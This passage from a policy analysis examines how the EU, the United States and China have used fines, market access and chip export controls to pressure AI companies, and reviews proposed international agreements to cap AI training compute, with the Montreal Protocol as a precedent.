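Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview has not publicly said that it paid any of them. The company argues that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that European law does not apply to it. The regulators have no local subsidiary to pursue or sales to block, and American courts do not usually collect penalties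 for foreign governments. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which might discourage them from visiting Europe.

European regulators had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden fined its own police for using the tool, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it would be illegal. Regulators could deny Clearview a European market, but they could not make it delete its images of Europeans' faces. A lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law achieved more. Clearview settled it in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

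### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek had European users. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still reach the website.

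The same authority had more success with OpenAI, which blocked ChatGPT in Italy after receiving a similar order in March 2023. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI wanted paying customers across Europe, and other European regulators had begun asking questions too. DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and earned little or nothing from Italians, so it had less reason to negotiate.

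DeepSeek did give way on a smaller matter. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case because the company had not warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek promised better warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 without a fine. A Chinese developer may accept a European demand that places almost no burden on it, even when it has little to lose by refusing.

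### Nobody left to fine

Blocking DeepSeek's app and website would not have removed its R1 model from Italy. Knight (2025) points out in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* that people can download the model's weights or use it through a cloud company. A regulator can put pressure on the developer of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, and often on an app store the chatbot depends on, but a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without either.

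The AI Act leaves few other parties to penalise. According to the law firm Freshfields, it places duties on importers and distributors of AI systems but not on those of general-purpose models, so a website that only offers a model's weights for download has no such duties. A business that builds a product on the model takes on duties for the product, but does not normally become responsible for the model itself unless it retrains the model on a large scale. People who run the model for private purposes have no duties as users.

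Developers of free and open-source models do not even have to appoint a representative, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

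6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 probably added comparatively little. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may exceed it. Even then, a recall order could not delete the copies already on European computers.

### Who pays the fines

European regulators can collect most easily from companies that do a lot of business in Europe, and most of those in technology are American. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* reports that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications technology services. According to the report, the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024. ITIF, a Washington think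 tank with funding from technology companies, considers the European rules discriminatory and wants governments to stop burdening Western companies that compete with China.

The 83% figure does not prove discrimination. The maximum fine rises with turnover, so a few penalties against very large companies dominate the total. In 2023, for example, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion. American companies also serve much of Europe through Irish subsidiaries, and some of those sales may not count as imports from the United States. But the sums help explain why Washington has taken up the companies' complaints.

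### Tariffs, chips and visas

The Trump administration has tried to weaken European digital rules with visa bans and threats of tariffs and other trade restrictions. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations harmed American companies. That August he threatened such countries with additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. In December, 11 days after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify. A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

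The EU has its Anti-Coercion Instrument for threats of this kind, but it has also kept enforcing its laws. In late July 2026, European regulators fined large technology companies billions of euros within a week, according to Fortune (2026), and the AI Office's powers took effect on schedule a few days later.

Canada gave way much faster. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later. About three quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc.

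### Who wanted the 2026 delays

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

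In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives from European industry, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on European competitiveness, said the high-risk rules should wait, and the German and French leaders backed a delay in November. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The Commission attributes the amendment to practical problems that emerged in its 2025 consultations.

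The choice of which rules to delay also suggests that European industry influenced the decision. The delayed high-risk rules apply to many European banks, employers and manufacturers. The US government complained mainly about the DMA, the rules for online platforms and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, none of which the AI amendment suspended. Still, American companies also lobbied for the delay, and the tariff threats may have made commissioners more willing to listen to European industry. American pressure probably helped, but the EU had enough reasons of its own to postpone the high-risk rules without it.

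### China's terms for foreign products

The EU mostly checks general-purpose models after developers have released them, while China decides which companies may enter its market. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and its models must respect "core socialist values". Foreign cloud companies also need Chinese partners. Microsoft and Amazon license their cloud technology to Chinese companies, which operate the services and hold the necessary permits.

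Apple launched its AI features in the United States in 2024 but needed approval from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to offer them on Chinese iPhones. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the trade war with Washington was delaying the approval. The regulator approved the features in July 2026, and Apple's partners are reportedly Alibaba and Baidu (Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The Chinese version lacks Siri AI (The Business Index (2026), in *Tim Cook Gets Apple Intelligence Into China Two Years Late*).

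Apple thus accepted China's terms but refused the EU's. One likely reason is that it could satisfy China by using Chinese partners' models for Chinese customers, without changing anything for customers elsewhere, whereas the Commission wanted it to open the iPhone to rival assistants. Apple was also under pressure to move quickly in China, where it was losing buyers to Huawei and other local brands that already had AI features.

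Beijing cannot use this method on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither offers its models in China. They have no Chinese sales to lose.

### Which rules spread

European rules are most likely to spread when they concern the model as a whole, such as requirements to assess its risks for the AI Office or protect its weights against theft, because developers sell the same model everywhere. Marks that identify AI-generated images may spread too, since a developer gains little by removing them for users outside Europe. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate European code on such marks, and OpenAI has extended its marking to audio, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI began marking images before the European rule applied, and California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

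Companies meet other demands country by country. OpenAI added an age check for users in Italy and Apple found partners in China, because a local version was cheap to produce. Apple withheld a feature when a local version would have meant giving rivals access to the iPhone.

Training a frontier model costs too much for developers to build a separate one for Europe, but they could respond to a European cap on training by not selling the larger model there. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion in Europe and €80 billion elsewhere, and a model above the cap would raise its earnings elsewhere by 10%, or €8 billion after the cost of training. If the EU barred only that model, the developer could keep selling its older one in Europe and gain €8 billion by breaking the cap. If the EU barred the whole company, the developer would lose €20 billion to gain €8 billion, so it would comply. The AI Act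 lets the Commission withdraw a model, but does not let it shut a developer out of Europe altogether for training one abroad.

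## China: what denial has slowed and what it has not compelled

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off American supplies to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm whose largest shareholder is a state-owned company. ZTE had admitted sending American equipment to Iran and North Korea, and Commerce found that the company had then lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE needed American chips and software for its phones and network equipment. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had ceased.

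Xi Jinping asked President Trump for help. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and pay for a compliance team, chosen by Commerce, for ten years. Commerce lifted the ban in July. The Senate voted to reimpose it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law.

The ban would probably have destroyed ZTE, but the company could afford the fine and had good reason to think that paying it would end the ban. Washington's demands concerned ZTE's own exports and management, so Beijing did not have to change any policy, and it wanted the firm to survive.

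TikTok depended on American customers. Trump ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business in August 2020, but courts blocked him. The same month, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a veto over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. In 2024 Congress passed a law penalising app stores and hosting companies for serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold. ByteDance refused, the Supreme Court upheld the law, and TikTok went dark in the United States for about half a day. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

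A sale of TikTok's US business nearly went through in April 2025, but Beijing withheld its approval after Trump raised tariffs. It relented during trade talks that autumn, and the deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses and 19.9% of a new American-controlled company, to which it licenses the algorithm. Reaching this compromise took Washington more than five years and required Beijing's consent.

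Huawei lost its American supplies in 2019 and its chips from TSMC in 2020. It sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China, and by 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 peak. But Huawei still depended partly on foreign technology. SMIC used foreign machines, and Huawei obtained more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC through an intermediary, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

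ZTE and TikTok's owner both gave way even though China is not a US ally, so dependence on the United States can be enough to compel a Chinese company. Huawei also depended on American technology, but Commerce never published terms for getting off the Entity List, so Huawei had no way to comply and a strong reason to look for substitutes. The three cases are weak evidence of whether Beijing itself would yield, since ZTE's penalties required nothing of Beijing and TikTok's sale went ahead only after Beijing agreed.

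### Four years of changing chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. This was a policy of denial, because it offered Beijing nothing in return for changing its behavior.

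The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance (4,800 TPP, the measure later used in the Diffusion Rule) and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and legally sold the A800 and H800 to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 Commerce stopped relying on connection speed, so Nvidia designed the H20, whose 2,368 TPP was just under one of the new limits.

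| Nvidia chip | Rated speed (TPP) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Barred since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Restricted in April 2025, licensed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,824 | Licensed case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Barred |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's rated speed but slightly faster memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users. The Trump administration restricted its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which is almost seven times as fast as the H20.

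Under the H200 arrangement, Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. If each chip cost about $30,000, that was some 80,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 8% of the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

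### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 as the administration was moving to license the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill with congressional oversight of arms sales and says it covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving an export to China, Russia or a few other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI Overwatch Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* explains that Congress would then have 30 days to block the export by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026.

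That power may be weaker than it looks, because the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one.

The version now before Congress adds a ban that does not depend on such a vote. The Business Times reports that the ban would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad and keep the 30-day review for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 9 December 2026 the Act is not law. Like the MATCH Act, it is part of the negotiated defence bill.

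A statutory ban would make American policy steadier after the reversals of 2025. It would also leave the administration little room to offer China Blackwell chips in exchange for a promise about AI, at least until the 18 months were up.

### Chinese chips

Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was rated at about four fifths the speed of Nvidia's H100. That April, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system of 384 such chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but used almost four times as much electricity. China can supply the electricity fairly easily, but finding five times as many chips for each system is harder.

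Rated speed also leaves out software and reliability. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that it ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has had more than a year to improve since then.

Estimates of output vary with what analysts count. Commerce's figure of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 was a forecast of what Huawei could make, while some higher estimates included chips built from TSMC dies that Huawei had stockpiled. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official who supports the controls, compared total computing power instead of chip counts. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei's output was about 5% of Nvidia's that year and would fall to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. He had to assume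 how many usable chips SMIC would produce, took the performance of future chips from Huawei's plans, and left out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This measures something different, since it includes the Nvidia chips they had bought. It excludes rented chips and doesn't account for how well the companies use their own.

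### How far behind the models are

The Commerce Department has its own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

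CAISI fitted *θ* and *δ* to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time. The closest American match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

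On DeepSeek's own tests, the gap was about two months. CAISI's tests included two that were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained on the questions. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were nearly level in mathematics. The overall gap therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets, though CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. Its hacking score for DeepSeek was partly an estimate from a sample of tasks.

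Newer estimates of the gap are smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by the Beijing developer Z.ai, was similar overall to an American model released about six months earlier, in December 2025. At hacking, it matched an American model from February. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It still raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year later and built what was probably the best open-weight model of its day.

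How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the test. In July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and app interfaces on the evaluation site Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on that one set of tests, so it is less certain than the scores for other models.

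*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure. It uses a single index of model performance and matches each open-weight model with the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap on this measure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

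Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed set of tests can also mislead, because each test suits the models of its time. The difference in ability behind a gap of a given number of months can also change. If American developers are improving faster than they were a year ago, a three-month gap may now reflect as large a difference in ability as a six-month gap did then.

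On these measures, the best public Chinese models were between two and eight months behind in 2026. That is a small gap for companies with about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, and distillation may partly explain it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint investigation that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The chip controls do nothing to stop distillation, though a developer that learns mainly by copying would find it hard to take the lead.

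The chip shortage is easier to see in how many people a Chinese company can serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

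### What Beijing can withhold

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in products such as car motors and missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them. Short of magnets, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May. Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China later that month, then allowed them again in July under a deal to restore magnet exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the renewed H20 sales were part of the same deal.

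In October Beijing added five more metals to its controls and copied the American method of regulating sales between other countries. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for some products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. In the truce of 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended the ownership rule that had covered Nexperia.

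Beijing had thus persuaded the United States to loosen one chip control and shelve another rule, although the main 2022 controls stayed in place. Beijing's leverage will probably shrink as it is used, too. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

China also has laws against obeying foreign sanctions. Rules from January 2021 let its Commerce Ministry forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, bars anyone from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue. Beijing has used these powers sparingly, but a Chinese laboratory that stopped a training run at Washington's request might break Chinese law. In 2025 the authorities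 reportedly advised leading AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

Beijing can weaken American offers to sell chips as well as American threats. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, citing security. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Officials also told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. When the H200 became available, customs officers at first turned it away, but Beijing later approved some purchases. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, so Beijing may have been protecting Huawei's sales, bargaining for something better, or both.

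### Free models and foreign users

Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the American economy, and the House committees found that much of this use is hard to track. The committees received documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of Cursor, a popular programming tool. Low prices and the freedom to adapt the models explain much of their appeal. The committees also see a state strategy. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence.

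The committees compare this with Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison works for the cost of switching but less well for leverage, because Beijing can't take back a model that an American company has already downloaded. It could withhold the next version, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but the company could keep using the old one while it looked for another supplier. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate terms with the developer.

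Free models matter more as a limit on American leverage. A country that fears losing access to Claude or GPT can keep a Chinese model in reserve, though it still needs chips to run one. Washington has little control over the spread of such models even at home. It debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

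Supporters of the controls argue that China would have far more computing power without them. Chinese companies have the money and electricity to build much larger data centres, and they ordered Nvidia chips whenever both governments let them. A lead of even a few months may matter if AI is helping to build the next generation of models. China's lack of chips could also give the United States leverage in talks about AI.

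Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Others quoted in Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) say that selling second-best chips keeps Beijing dependent on American technology. Lutnick made the same argument for selling the H20 in 2025. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips fell from 95% to zero, which left Huawei and its Chinese rivals with customers who had preferred Nvidia.

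The usual explanation for China's shift to domestic chips, that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, fits the government better than the companies. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls, and discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips when they became available again. But Alibaba and Tencent had little commercial reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's A100. The controls gave them a reason, and Beijing's later instructions were easier to follow because the companies had already done some of the work.

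The effect on self-sufficiency also depends on what Washington withholds. Denying China chips creates customers for Huawei, but Huawei can sell them fewer chips if China is also denied chipmaking machines. Washington restricted both in 2022, but its allies matched the machine controls late and only in part. The controls could therefore have sped up Chinese investment and still left China with less computing power for years. McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output is consistent with that outcome, if his assumptions about SMIC hold.

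Smuggling weakens the case for the controls but does not overturn it. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that China now has $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and argues that stopping the smuggling would not fix America's deeper competitiveness problems. Both claims may be true, but $10 billion is less than a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter.

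The claim about bargaining power has the least support so far. Washington has traded access to its chips for a share of Nvidia's revenue, tariff income and a supply of magnets. It attached security conditions to the H200 licences, but nobody has reported that it asked Beijing to limit training or adopt a safety rule in return. A threat to withhold the H200 is also weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping it and Chinese companies have had to plan without it.

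### China's own safety rules

No foreign pressure, American or otherwise, is known to have made Beijing change its AI safety rules or a Chinese developer stop or limit a training run. The closest case is DeepSeek's promise to Italy to warn users more clearly about false answers, a consumer protection measure by one company.

China's AI rules serve its own aims of censorship, fraud prevention and public order. They require security assessments for public chatbots and, since September 2025, labels on AI-generated content. Zhipu signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before Washington put it on the Entity List. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments reached that agreement through talks, and neither announced a threat or a concession on chips.

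Chinese developers have also taken precautions without any public demand from abroad. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of testing and stronger safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai may have been thinking of foreign customers or regulators, or of the harm the model could do. Anyone who downloads the weights can still remove the safeguards, which according to the House committees takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

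This is weak evidence about what pressure could achieve, because Washington has not publicly tried it. Its controls were meant to keep chips away from China whatever Beijing did about safety. A private demand could have failed, or even succeeded, without anyone outside the two governments knowing. The ZTE case suggests that a Chinese company might accept American inspectors if it badly needed American chips and Beijing wanted it to have them, but Beijing is now telling its companies to do without those chips.

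## Agreements to restrain AI: what leverage could enforce

No threat is known to have made Beijing limit AI training, so an agreement to restrain AI would probably need China's consent. A few researchers have drafted or analysed such agreements. Their papers are best read as design studies of what governments would have to do to make an agreement hold, whether or not any government is willing to do it.

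Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest draft of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people can build it safely, which they think might take decades. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

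### The Scher agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governs the agreement. Other states with power over AI development could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The agreement itself would be open to every country.

The main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Training below 10²² would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk only above 10²⁵. People could keep using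 existing models.

The rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as large developers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, about 40% of the rated speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower training limit and about five years to reach the upper one.

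Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban may well be the hardest part of the agreement for a democracy to accept.

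Countries that stayed out of an agreement would first face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If they worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and eventually take stronger action to disrupt that work. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### Checking on a rival

Inspectors would have to find the chips before they could check how the owners were using them. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Electricity data could help find a large site, since 10,000 H100s need more than ten megawatts, but a cluster of 16 needs only about 20 kilowatts, which is easy to hide among other users.

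Once the chips were in monitored data centres, inspectors would have to determine whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring, but the technology is at an early stage. If neither side trusted such monitoring, Barnett suggests, governments could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power. That would be easier to verify, but the owners would lose all the income from running AI.

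The ban on research would be harder to check than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could track and interview them. Barnett adds that a secret programme would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Monitoring these researchers would not help much if AI systems could do the research themselves.

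Even an honest government may have AI chips in military data centres that it does not want a rival to enter. Unless it lets inspectors in, it cannot easily prove that it is not training a prohibited model there.

### How members could leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on training and asks when members should be able to raise it or leave the agreement. The NATO countries and China have signed, but some states outside the agreement have a smaller but still significant ability to develop frontier AI. Other researchers have proposed that members jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt the others' work. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that members cannot halt one another's work, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

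A damaged reputation harms a government less if that government expects to need little from other countries afterwards. Finke notes that reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, navies, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none included conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to train larger models.

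Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines an outsider that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume training about when the outsider's data centre was finished. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites have longer notice periods.

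### Rivals first

Finke adopts a cap like the one in the Scher agreement, and Barnett helped to write that agreement, so the three papers are not independent evidence that the design would work. They imply that the United States and China would first have to consent and accept each other's inspectors. The two countries could then press those that depend on either of them, and deny chips to any that still refused.

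Leverage over those other countries would be much stronger if China joined the agreement, because China is the main alternative supplier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host state would lose $10 billion without American chips but could recover $6 billion of that with Chinese ones, so its dependence is $4 billion. If China also refuses to supply it, its dependence rises to $10 billion. Under the condition for compliance set out earlier, the state would then accept a demand two and a half times as costly in response to the same threat.

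China also has influence in countries where the United States has little, such as Russia. But joint pressure from both countries can still fail. China has voted for United Nations sanctions against North Korea since 2006, though it has enforced them unevenly, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known precedent for this order of events is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had joined. The United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had all joined by January 1989.

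The members then restricted trade with non-members, ending CFC imports from them in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the rules.

South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Taiwan could not join because of its diplomatic status, but it also cut its use of CFCs, largely to avoid losing trade. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the restrictions on trade with non-members were essential to the treaty's success. Members had good reason to enforce them because they did not want production to move to countries without limits. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

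China and India could make their own CFCs and had huge domestic markets, so trade restrictions threatened them less, and they held out for money. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and promised to raise it from $160 million to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like other developing countries, they also had ten extra years to comply.

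The Montreal Protocol is therefore evidence that joint pressure can work on countries that depend on trade with the members, but it gives less reason to expect that such pressure could coerce a large country with its own production. China's position on AI is closer to its own position on CFCs in 1990 than to South Korea's.

AI would also be harder to replace than CFCs. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs, and a refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. No known substitute for a more capable AI model gives its owner the same commercial and military advantages. A fund for countries that gave up such models would have to be far larger than the one for CFCs.

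The Montreal Protocol's ban on products would also be hard to apply to AI. The protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Most products of AI are likewise made with it but don't contain it. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed an imported engine with the help of an illegal model.

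### A group without China

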